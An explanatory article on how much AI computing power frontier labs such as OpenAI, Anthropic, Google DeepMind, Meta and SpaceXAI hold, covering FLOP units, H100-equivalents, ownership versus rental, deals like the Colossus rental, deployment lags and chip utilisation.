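# How much computing power frontier AI labs hold, and what it says about capability, danger and economic value

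## What is counted when people count AI compute

Compute is the AI industry's word for computing power. Modern AI models consist of billions of numbers, and building or using one means multiplying and adding those numbers on a huge scale. The companies that make the most capable models, known as frontier labs, therefore need enormous quantities of specialised chips. Much of these labs' work is secret, but their chips are harder to hide because they cost tens of billions of dollars a year, need as much electricity as a city and fill buildings visible in satellite photographs. That makes compute one of the few inputs to AI progress that outsiders can estimate. The fullest public estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases of chips, data centres and models.

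Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) defines a lab's compute as the AI chips that the lab has access to and that are running in data centres, weighted by how powerful each chip is.

### What an AI chip does

Current AI models are neural networks. Each consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with what the user types. Nearly all of this combining is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying pairs of numbers from two grids and adding up the products. AI chips are specialized to do this very fast.

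Google's version is the TPU, or tensor processing unit. *How to Think About TPUs*, part of the online engineering guide *How To Scale Your Model*, describes it as a core that specialises in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory. The chip copies a chunk of the parameters and a chunk of the input from that memory, feeds both into the multiplying unit, and copies the result back while the next chunks are being loaded. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* describes the multiplying unit as a grid of thousands of small circuits, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. Nvidia's chips are GPUs, which were first designed for computer graphics and now include units called tensor cores that also multiply matrices. Amazon has its own chip family, Trainium.

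Matrix multiplication suits this kind of hardware because the arithmetic grows faster than the data. Doubling the side of two square matrices gives the chip four times as many numbers to fetch but eight times as many operations to do. If the matrices are large enough, the multiplying circuits stay busy instead of sitting idle while data arrives from memory, as they do with small matrices.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

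AI compute is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions, so a multiply-and-add counts as two. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. It relates to a total FLOP count as speed relates to distance.

People often confuse a total number of operations with a rate per second, partly because "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" look alike. A commenter on the forum post *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead* gives an example from a chat server. Someone had read that the human brain uses about 10¹⁶ flops and that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, needed about 10²³ flops to train. They concluded that GPT-3 had used ten million times more than a brain, and wondered why human-level AI had not arrived. But the brain figure is per second and the GPT-3 figure is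 a total, so dividing the second by the first gives ten million seconds. On those numbers, training GPT-3 took about as many operations as a brain performs in four months.

A chip's speed also depends on how many bits each number uses. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but quicker to multiply. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second (989 teraFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Any figure in FLOP/s is therefore ambiguous by a factor of about two unless the number format is given.

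### Training, experiments and inference

Labs put their chips to three uses. Training makes the model. The chips run text through the network in small pieces called tokens, compare the network's output with what it should have been, and adjust the parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the usual rule for the cost. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the adjustments takes about twice as many again, which makes six:

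training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in this calculation.

Inference is running a finished model to answer requests or do work. It needs only the forward step, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a thousand-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which an H100 running at its 16-bit peak would complete in a fifth of a second. That is tiny compared with training, but a lab must repeat it for every answer, and OpenAI has around a billion users.

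The remaining use gets less attention. Before the run that produces a named model, labs do smaller trial runs, generate artificial training data, test ideas that mostly fail, and train models they never release. The final runs took less than half of R&D compute spending at all three companies for which Denain and Wu had figures (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 2026). Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, so much of the "training" consists of inference.

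### A stock, a run and a bill

"How much compute does this lab have?" can have three answers in three different units.

A lab's "compute" can mean its stock of chips on a given date, the total number of operations used to train one model, or its yearly bill in dollars. The stock is measured as a rate, the number of operations the chips could do each second, while the training total is measured in FLOP. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the stock at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million H100 chips and cites a reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for that year. Readers cannot tell from either figure how large a model OpenAI trained.

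Suppose a lab trains one model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days, using 16-bit numbers. No training run keeps its chips at their rated peak, because they wait for data from memory and from each other, so calculating the run's total compute also requires a utilisation figure. This example uses 40%, within the 30–50% range that Epoch AI gives as typical for large runs.

1. One H100 peaks at 989 teraFLOP/s, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.
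2. 100,000 of them peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. This is the stock.
3. At 40% utilisation they deliver 3.96 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
4. Ninety days of 86,400 seconds each make 7.776 million seconds.
5. 3.96 × 10¹⁹ × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is the training compute.

The cost of renting chips depends on chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours each is rented. Renting 100,000 chips for 90 days uses 216 million chip-hours. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for a broadly similar chip, that costs between about $320 million and $650 million.

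A run of that size is near the top of the public record. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and the institute has listed its successor Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, as the largest known. (Labs now publish so little that larger runs may well have gone unrecorded.)

The total depends heavily on the assumptions. At 30% utilisation it falls to 2.3 × 10²⁶. If the lab trains in 8-bit numbers and still reaches 40% of the higher peak, the original total doubles to 6.2 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI has argued that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and a nine-month run on the same 100,000 chips would triple the original total. OpenAI's whole stock at the end of 2025 could in theory have finished the 90-day run in about five days. No lab would use all its chips this way, because it also needs them to serve customers and run experiments,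 so a lab's stock alone is weak evidence of the size of any one model.

Spending is the least precise of the three measures. A lab that doubles its stock of chips in December has twice as many at the end of the year, but its spending for the year barely changes. Prices also change. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance every year since 2023. But the hourly price of renting a chip rose by around 30% in the first months of 2026. Annualised figures can also overstate how much a lab has spent. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, which it also expresses as close to $40 billion a year. Reports put the company's compute spending in the previous two quarters at about $3 billion and $6 billion, so the total for the first nine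 months was nearer $19 billion.

### The H100-equivalent

Labs use many kinds of chip, and simply counting them gives old and new chips equal weight. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, for example, the number of TPUs that Google's supplier Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, while their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster.

Epoch AI (2026) therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents, or H100e. The definition is:

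H100e of a fleet = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1,979 teraFLOP/s)

The 1,979 teraFLOP/s is the H100's peak, so one H100 is 1 H100e. For the TPUv7, Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists a peak of 4,614 teraFLOP/s in 8-bit format. Dividing that by 1,979 gives 2.33 H100e per chip, so a million TPUv7s are about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 peaks at 1,299 teraFLOP/s, or 0.66 H100e. A lab with 100,000 of each chip would have 300,000 chips and a little under 400,000 H100e.

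A "dense" speed is a chip's rated speed without a feature that skips some multiplications when the parameters contain zeros in a suitable pattern. The feature doubles the rated speed of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia lists the doubled figures in its specifications. It lists the H100 at 3,958 teraFLOP/s in 8-bit format, and a datasheet footnote explains that the speed without the feature is half that, or 1,979. The same table also shows 1,979 for 16-bit arithmetic, but there it is the doubled figure. Anyone who misses the footnote or copies a number from the wrong row will be off by a factor of two.

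The definition accepts 8-bit speeds for either floating-point or whole numbers, and the two can differ on the same chip. For an older TPU, the v5p, Google Cloud lists 459 teraFLOP/s in 8-bit floating point, no faster than in 16-bit, while How To Scale Your Model gives 918 trillion operations a second for 8-bit whole numbers. The v5p therefore counts as 0.23 or 0.46 H100e, depending on which figure is used. For chips with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed.

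The H100e measures only a chip's peak arithmetic speed, so it leaves out how much memory the chip has, how fast data moves in and out of it, and how well its software works. Epoch AI says the conversion is approximate and is most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

### The five labs, and who wants the number

Epoch AI publishes estimates for the five developers that it believes had the most compute in 2025 and 2026:

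- OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 and set off the boom in AI chips.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models, for which demand has grown fastest in programming and other work by AI agents.
- Google DeepMind is the AI lab inside Google and makes the Gemini models.
- Meta Superintelligence Labs is the frontier AI division of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.
- SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is part of the rocket company SpaceX and makes the Grok models.

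All five labs are American. Epoch AI says this largely reflects how far its research has progressed, and that the leading Chinese labs would also qualify as frontier developers because they compete in capability with fewer chips. The five listed therefore have the most compute, but not necessarily the best models.

Forecasters count compute because it has grown fairly steadily, and they hope to use the trend to predict AI progress. The compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100e, and then divides that stock among companies. It projects that the largest two or three developers will each have 15–20% of the total, roughly ten times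 what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Governments want to know where the electricity for AI will come from and which countries the machines will be in. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, was written with such readers in mind. In its dataset of large AI machines, the United States has about 75% of the computing power and China 15%. If the trends it measured continue, the leading machine of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts of power, cost $200 billion in hardware and reach 2 × 10²² FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. That equals about 20 million H100s at 989 teraFLOP/s each, or roughly all the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

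The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for the total compute used to train a single model. A large stock of chips does not by itself put any of a lab's models over that threshold.

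## Owning chips, renting them and using them

A company can own AI chips, rent someone else's, or decide what the chips work on. One company may do all three, but often it does not. For example, Amazon built a group of data centres called Project Rainier for Anthropic. Amazon owns the chips, about a million Trainium2s in October 2025, while Anthropic uses them under contract and decides what they work on from hour to hour. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that most of the chips ran Claude for customers, and that Anthropic switched a portion to training in the evenings and paused the training when demand rose again the next day.

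A company's owned compute is the chips it has bought. Its contracted compute is the chips it has a right to use for some period, and its controlled compute is the chips whose work it can choose and change. Rainier counts as owned compute for Amazon, and as contracted and controlled compute for Anthropic.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world's total, or roughly 5 million H100 equivalents, including almost 4 million from its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Much of the compute outside these five companies belongs to smaller AI cloud companies called neoclouds, the largest of which is CoreWeave.

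OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's ownership count credits those chips to the cloud companies. Its separate count of use, which it launched with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), credits them to the labs. Rankings by ownership and by use look very different:

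| Company and lab | Owned, end of 2025 (million H100e) | Used by the lab, end of 2025 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Google DeepMind) | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Meta (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | about 0.55 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI | almost none | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | almost none | 1.2 |

OpenAI ranks last of the five labs for ownership and first for use, though its estimated range for use overlaps so much with DeepMind's that either could have been first. The ownership figures mostly count chips that manufacturers have sold, while the use figures count only chips that are running, but that difference is far too small to explain the reversal. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are missing from the table because they don't own any of the five labs. Together they owned about 7 million H100e, more than the five labs combined used.

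Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total, or about a million H100e. This counts only chips that mainland companies bought through official channels. It excludes chips smuggled past US export controls, which Epoch AI estimates separately. Epoch cites one estimate, by the researchers Grunewald and Fist, that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024. That number is large compared with a million but very small compared with what the hyperscalers own. The 5% share also excludes compute that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad, which is harder to put an upper limit on. Rented compute can be substantial, as in the case of OpenAI, which uses a large amount of compute but owns almost none.

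These are still Epoch AI's latest complete ownership shares, because its data for the first quarter of 2026 were not final when it calculated them. The shares could change a good deal by the end of 2026. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the total stock is growing at the same rate, chips sold during 2026 will make up about 60% of the world's AI compute by the end of the year.

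The line between owning and renting chips is not always clear. Outside investors own part of some of xAI's data centres, but Epoch AI still counts those chips as xAI's. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and then rents it out to its own customers, so the same chips are rented twice. Anthropic is now adding an arrangement somewhere between owning and renting, which has no obvious place in a table of buyers and cloud companies. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes a strategy called Anthropic Direct, in which partners supply the land, power and day-to-day operation of a data centre while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Anthropic's five-year leases of TPU capacity from the chipmaker Broadcom come to about $161 billion in rent, most of it for chips still to be delivered.

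### The other users inside Google and Meta

Google's chips provide about three times as much compute as OpenAI has, but Google DeepMind gets only part of it. Google rents some chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, and needs others for search, advertising, maps and translation. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind gets a little under half of the total.

DeepMind's share of Google's computing power is hard to define. Google reports how much of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, but that business includes both chips rented to outsiders and chips that run DeepMind's Gemini models for companies. The AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results are also hard to classify, because they are part of an older product but use DeepMind's work. Epoch AI counts the compute used for them as DeepMind's.

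Meta also uses some of its GPUs for recommendations rather than generative AI. The systems that pick posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram are now large transformers, the same broad type of neural network as a chatbot, and Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs. They support an advertising business that brings in more than $200 billion a year. In early 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes these systems, and not to generative AI.

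The parent company's fleet still matters to the lab as a reserve. Google or Meta could decide on its own to move chips from recommendations to its frontier lab, though it would lose some advertising revenue. To get more chips, OpenAI has to find a supplier and sign a contract. Google cannot so easily take back chips it has promised to a customer, so the part of its fleet that serves Anthropic is a poor guide to how many chips DeepMind could use.

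### Models that run on a cloud company's own service

A business can buy access to Claude or one of OpenAI's models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, rather than directly from the lab. The cloud company then runs the model on chips in its own data centres. Whether to count those chips as the lab's is debatable. They run the lab's model and may earn it money, but the lab may be unable to move them to research.

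The two labs have treated this business differently in their accounts. Anthropic books everything the customer pays as its own revenue, pays for the compute, and records the cloud company's cut as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only its 20% share of the sales that Microsoft made this way, and did not pay for the compute. So if a customer spent $100 on each lab's model through a cloud, Anthropic would report $100 of revenue and a compute bill, while OpenAI would report $20 and no compute bill. (Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of these Microsoft sales.)

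Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so its figure for Anthropic includes this cloud-run compute and its figure for OpenAI probably does not. Epoch estimates that this compute makes up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total, and that including it would raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%.

This makes the published comparison inconsistent. Epoch AI's central estimates give OpenAI about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Leaving cloud-run models out of both totals raises the ratio to about 1.6, and including them in both, with the full 25% for OpenAI, raises it to about 1.8.

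The 10% estimate for Anthropic may be too low. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's sales through cloud companies came to roughly $1 billion in 2025, or 20–25% of the revenue it earned from running its models. It based this on a report that Anthropic had paid those companies $360 million that year, and on its own reasoning that they kept 20–40% of each sale. But Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) found $2.16 billion of such sales in Anthropic's own accounts, 47% of its revenue. The cloud companies had kept only about 16% of these sales. If twice the sales meant twice the compute, the cloud-run share in 2025 was nearer 20%. Anthropic may have served some of those sales from chips it manages itself, which would lower the share.

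The share has probably fallen since. Cloud companies still brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. But serving all customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in those months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If a dollar of sales needs the same compute whoever makes the sale, models sold through clouds used at most about 13% of the total.

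### The Colossus rental

Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 are data centres near Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's xAI built for its Grok models. In May 2026 their owner, SpaceX, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor (The Decoder, *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*). Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about 280,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

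SpaceX told investors that the deal was a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity" (quoted in The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*). *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a less flattering explanation from Bloomberg, that SpaceX had tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres and had run into communication delays and mismatched chips.

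The deal soon grew, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) showed in *Anthropic and SpaceX* by comparing what the two companies had told regulators. In June, SpaceX described payments of $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs across both sites. By October, Anthropic was describing payments of about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was available, and up to $120.5 billion in total by some point in 2029.

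SpaceX owns all these chips, but a count based on who uses them would assign Colossus 1 to SpaceXAI until May 2026 and to Anthropic afterwards. Adding SpaceX's chips to Anthropic's compute would therefore count Colossus 1 twice.

It is uncertain how much computing power is left for Grok. Epoch AI put the two sites at about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026 and subtracted Colossus 1, which leaves about 1.1 million. The June figure of 325,000 GPUs implies that Anthropic was also getting around 100,000 in Colossus 2. If those were GB200s, the newer Nvidia chips that Anthropic said it was adding there, they amounted to about 250,000 H100e, leaving SpaceXAI with about 0.9 million. Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, then agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October. SpaceX was also training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, according to a passage of its share prospectus reproduced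 in Willison (2026), so rival labs' models share the site.

SpaceX can also take its chips back, because either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice once initial periods run out in January and March 2027. Musk said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models if the agreements ended.

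### Training plans, profit and government power

How much compute a lab controls, and for how long, matters most for predicting what it will train next. Rainier counts in full for Anthropic even though Amazon owns it. Chips on which a cloud company runs Claude for its own customers count for little, because Anthropic may be unable to reassign them. The Colossus chips are less dependable than Rainier's, because Anthropic could lose them partway through a training run of more than 90 days. Anthropic said it would use them mainly to serve Claude subscribers, in which case losing them would probably mean slower service or tighter usage limits rather than an unfinished model.

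Profit depends more on the contracts. Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. If demand for Claude fell, Anthropic would bear much of the loss and its suppliers would still be paid. SpaceX bears more of the risk in its agreements with Anthropic, because Anthropic can leave. Its departure would hurt SpaceX, which got 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from one unnamed customer that Bloomberg has reported is Anthropic.

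A government that wants to intervene needs to know who owns and operates the machines, and where they are. The operator can switch chips off, turn a customer away or report what a customer is doing. Since five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, the US government could reach most of it through those companies. Other governments have some leverage too, because US hyperscalers often build data centers abroad, but Epoch AI's ownership figures do not show which country the chips are in. They also do not show when a Chinese company rents compute in a third country, which a government would have to learn from the cloud provider.

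Private owners already have some of this power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute while developing competing models. Anthropic has warned investors that its business could suffer if outside suppliers "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its access, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

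## Installed capacity and usable capacity

When a lab signs a contract for compute, the chips may not exist yet. Suppliers still have to build them, ship them, wire them into racks and find the electricity to run them. The lab then has to keep the chips busy and run its work efficiently. Some capacity is lost at every step, so one accurate figure for a lab's compute can be several times another if they describe different stages.

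| Stage | A chip counts if | Public figures of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted | a lab has signed for it, even for delivery years ahead | Totals in share prospectuses; announcements of future gigawatts |
| Sold | its maker has booked the revenue | Epoch AI's ownership estimates |
| Delivered | it has reached the data centre | Few; shipment counts such as Broadcom's come closest |
| Installed | it sits in a rack, wired to its neighbours | Companies' chip counts for a site |
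| Powered | the site has the electricity and cooling to run it | Gigawatt figures, such as OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 |
| Available | it works, and the lab may use it | Epoch AI's estimates for each lab |
| Busy | it has a job to run at that moment | Almost none |
| Doing useful work | its arithmetic moves the job forward | Utilisation rates, from technical papers and leaks |

Epoch AI's figures, such as 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI, measure the chips available to each lab, regardless of how much the lab uses them.

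### Contracts for future chips

The share prospectus that Anthropic made public in October 2026 describes each compute contract but leaves the total blank, so reporters added up the deals. Tom's Hardware reached $782–807 billion. MarketWatch reached up to $807 billion, but International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* points out that this sum mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen. Anthropic gave the official total as $895.4 billion in an amended version on 2 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Five weeks earlier, Reuters had seen a draft with a figure of $518 billion, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

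Some of the increase was new business. Between the September draft and the October filing, the ceiling on the SpaceX deal rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion, and the Microsoft minimum rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion. The totals also differ because the Tom's Hardware sum includes $125–150 billion of TPUs that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031, and the official total does not. Without those TPUs, the Tom's Hardware sum is about $657 billion, so roughly $240 billion of the official total must come from contracts that the October filing did not describe or from terms that changed afterwards.

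Much of this capacity does not exist yet. Microsoft's contract started in November 2026, and SpaceX should reach full delivery in December. Broadcom supplied some TPUs in 2026 and will supply more from 2027, when AMD's first chips also arrive. The cloud company Nscale will provide Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin systems and can bill Anthropic only as it delivers them. Another cloud company, Lambda, has a contract worth about $41.3 billion, but either side can cancel $34.9 billion of it if Lambda fails to lease a building in time. Infobae reports that about $213.8 billion of the official total depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing, facilities and regulatory approval.

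The dollar totals also make the future fleet look bigger than it is, because each one adds up years of rent. Amazon's minimum of $110 billion covers ten years, or $11 billion a year. Broadcom's $161.2 billion covers five-year leases, or about $32 billion a year. Broadcom's total is about 1.5 times Amazon's, but its yearly rate is about three times as high. The Broadcom leases cover only equipment, so Anthropic must also pay for buildings and electricity.

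Yearly spending rates are a better guide to how much capacity is still to come. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered everything. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year on all its compute. The comparison is rough because prices vary between deals, but it suggests that well over half of the capacity in those five contracts was not yet running.

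Under the payment schedule, about $69.8 billion, or 8% of the official total, falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. That percentage doesn't show what share of the chips will arrive in that time, because rent on a chip that starts work in 2027 may continue into the 2030s.

Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand has exceeded that capacity, it has had to buy compute at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. Infobae puts these purchases at $5 billion. A lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts can therefore still be short of chips in a given month.

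### Sold but not yet running

Chip companies such as Nvidia and Broadcom book a sale after they deliver the hardware. The buyer may be a manufacturer that assembles chips into servers, and the servers still have to reach a data centre and go into racks. The deployment lag is the time between the sale and the chip's first use. Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, with a central value of one quarter.

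Three months sounds short for a machine that may work for five years. It matters because the fleets are growing so quickly that recent purchases make up a large part of the total. If every chip waits equally long, then:

operating share = stock owned one lag ago ÷ stock owned now

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If a fleet grows steadily at that rate and new chips start running half a quarter after they are added, 87% of the fleet is running at any moment. The share falls to 76% with a lag of one quarter and 58% with a lag of two. If the fleet only doubled in a year, a one-quarter lag would leave 84% running.

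Google's stock of computing power grew about 3.7-fold during 2025 and Meta's about 2.8-fold. Epoch AI's central estimates are that 69% of Google's computing power and 74% of Meta's was running at the end of the year. For Google, that means about 3.4 million H100e were running out of 5.0 million. The other 1.6 million is as much as Epoch AI thinks Google DeepMind was using.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence for the lag itself is thin. It relies mainly on CoreWeave, which once reported about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it, and had cut this to a matter of weeks by late 2025. CoreWeave is only one company, and its business depends on installing chips quickly. Its figure also starts when the hardware arrives, so it leaves out any time the chips spent with a server manufacturer.

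New designs can take much longer to bring into use. Nvidia's GB200 comes in racks of 72 closely linked GPUs, and in early 2025 overheating reportedly delayed many installations for months after cloud companies had received the racks. Sales figures for the first half of 2025 therefore overstate the capacity in use by more than usual. Epoch AI knows of no similar problems with the GB200's successor, the GB300.

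Long installation delays across the industry should eventually reduce sales, because customers will stop paying for chips they can't install. Epoch AI therefore reasons that if Nvidia keeps reporting healthy sales, the industry probably did not have a severe bottleneck in the recent past. This argument is stronger for past years than for the latest quarter, because customers may stockpile chips for a while to secure their supply, keeping sales strong even as uninstalled chips accumulate.

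A single average lag also hides differences between chips. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips wait in storage for a year and the rest go into service almost at once. If sales triple the stock every year, applying the typical one-year delay to every chip would imply that only a third of the stock was running. The true share would be 56%, because a third of the chips sold in the past year would also be running.

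The lag also roughly indicates when new capacity will come into use. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. If the lag is within the assumed range, a chip shipped in the middle of that quarter would come into use between about October 2026 and February 2027.

### Waiting for electricity, or for customers

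An installed chip cannot run until the building has enough electricity and cooling. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company had chips in stock that it could not plug in. He said that finished buildings with power were now in short supply, rather than chips.

SpaceX has dealt with the same constraint by generating its own electricity. In September 2026 the company planned to add 660,000 GPUs by the end of the year, for a total of about 1.44 million, and was building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring its systems fully online, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). If the new chips are GB300s, Epoch AI's estimates of server power imply that each needs about 2.2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and other equipment. The 660,000 new GPUs would then draw roughly 1.5 gigawatts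 before cooling, more than the plant's full output. The reported number of GPUs can therefore be much larger than the number a site can power at once.

Anthropic has warned investors about the same risk. According to UA.News, its prospectus mentions power connections delayed by permits, lawsuits or supply problems, and shortages of chips and data-centre equipment. Even a connected site may not always draw full power. Anthropic has promised to use less electricity when grid demand peaks, which presumably means slowing some chips or switching them off for a few hours.

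Some data centres have chips and power but too little demand. Caiwei Chen reported in MIT Technology Review in March 2025 that, according to two Chinese news outlets, up to 80% of China's newly built AI computing capacity was unused. Developers had built many of the sites in remote regions with cheap electricity. These locations suited training but were poorly suited to answering users' requests, because distance adds delay. A count of installed chips would have included this unused capacity.

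SpaceX may have had a milder version of this problem at Colossus 1 before it rented the site to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware relayed reports that the site may have had more capacity than Grok's users needed. Downloads of the Grok app fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, a Croatian account of Bloomberg's reporting. Part of the January figure was a temporary spike, and daily users fell much less, from 13.9 million to 12.2 million.

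### How much of a busy chip's work is useful

A chip can have a job all day and still spend most of the day waiting for data. The usual measure of this loss in training is model FLOP utilisation, or MFU:

MFU = operations that the model's mathematics requires ÷ operations that the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time

For training, the numerator is 6 × parameters × tokens, the rule for training compute. It includes only the operations that the model needs. Engineers sometimes have the chips recalculate an intermediate result instead of storing it, to save memory, and the numerator excludes the repeated calculation.

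Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, is still one of the best-documented large training runs. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens using up to 16,384 H100s. Meta's model card gives the total as 30.84 million GPU-hours. The calculation is:

1. The model required 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. 30.84 million GPU-hours are 1.11 × 10¹¹ GPU-seconds.
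3. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the chips could have done 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
4. 3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1.10 × 10²⁶ ≈ 35%.

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 38–43% while training was running smoothly, depending on the setup. MFU over all the hours counted for the run is lower, and interruptions probably explain much of the gap.

Interruptions are common in large training runs because the chips exchange results after every step and none can continue until the slowest has finished. One broken chip can therefore stop thousands. Engineers then replace it, reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat any work done since the save. Over 54 days of one training run, Meta counted 466 interruptions, of which 419 were unplanned, or about one every three hours. Meta traced about 78% of the unplanned ones to confirmed or suspected hardware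 faults. Automatic restarts still kept the run productive more than 90% of the time. If chips failed at the same rate, a run on 100,000 H100s would be interrupted about every half hour.

Labs now publish much less about their training, and the recent figures come mostly from leaks. A person who had seen an internal memo told The Information that xAI's MFU was around 11% over several weeks, on about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. Mujtaba, citing the same outlet, gives 43–46% for Meta and Google in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*. At 43%, a lab would need about 128,000 of the same chips to match the usable compute xAI got from 500,000.

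That comparison may be unfair to xAI, because MFU can describe either one training run or a whole fleet. A fleet-wide average that includes idle chips and small experiments will be lower than the rate for one well-tuned run. The Information also notes that low utilisation is less of a problem when developers run finished models, since that work is more predictable.

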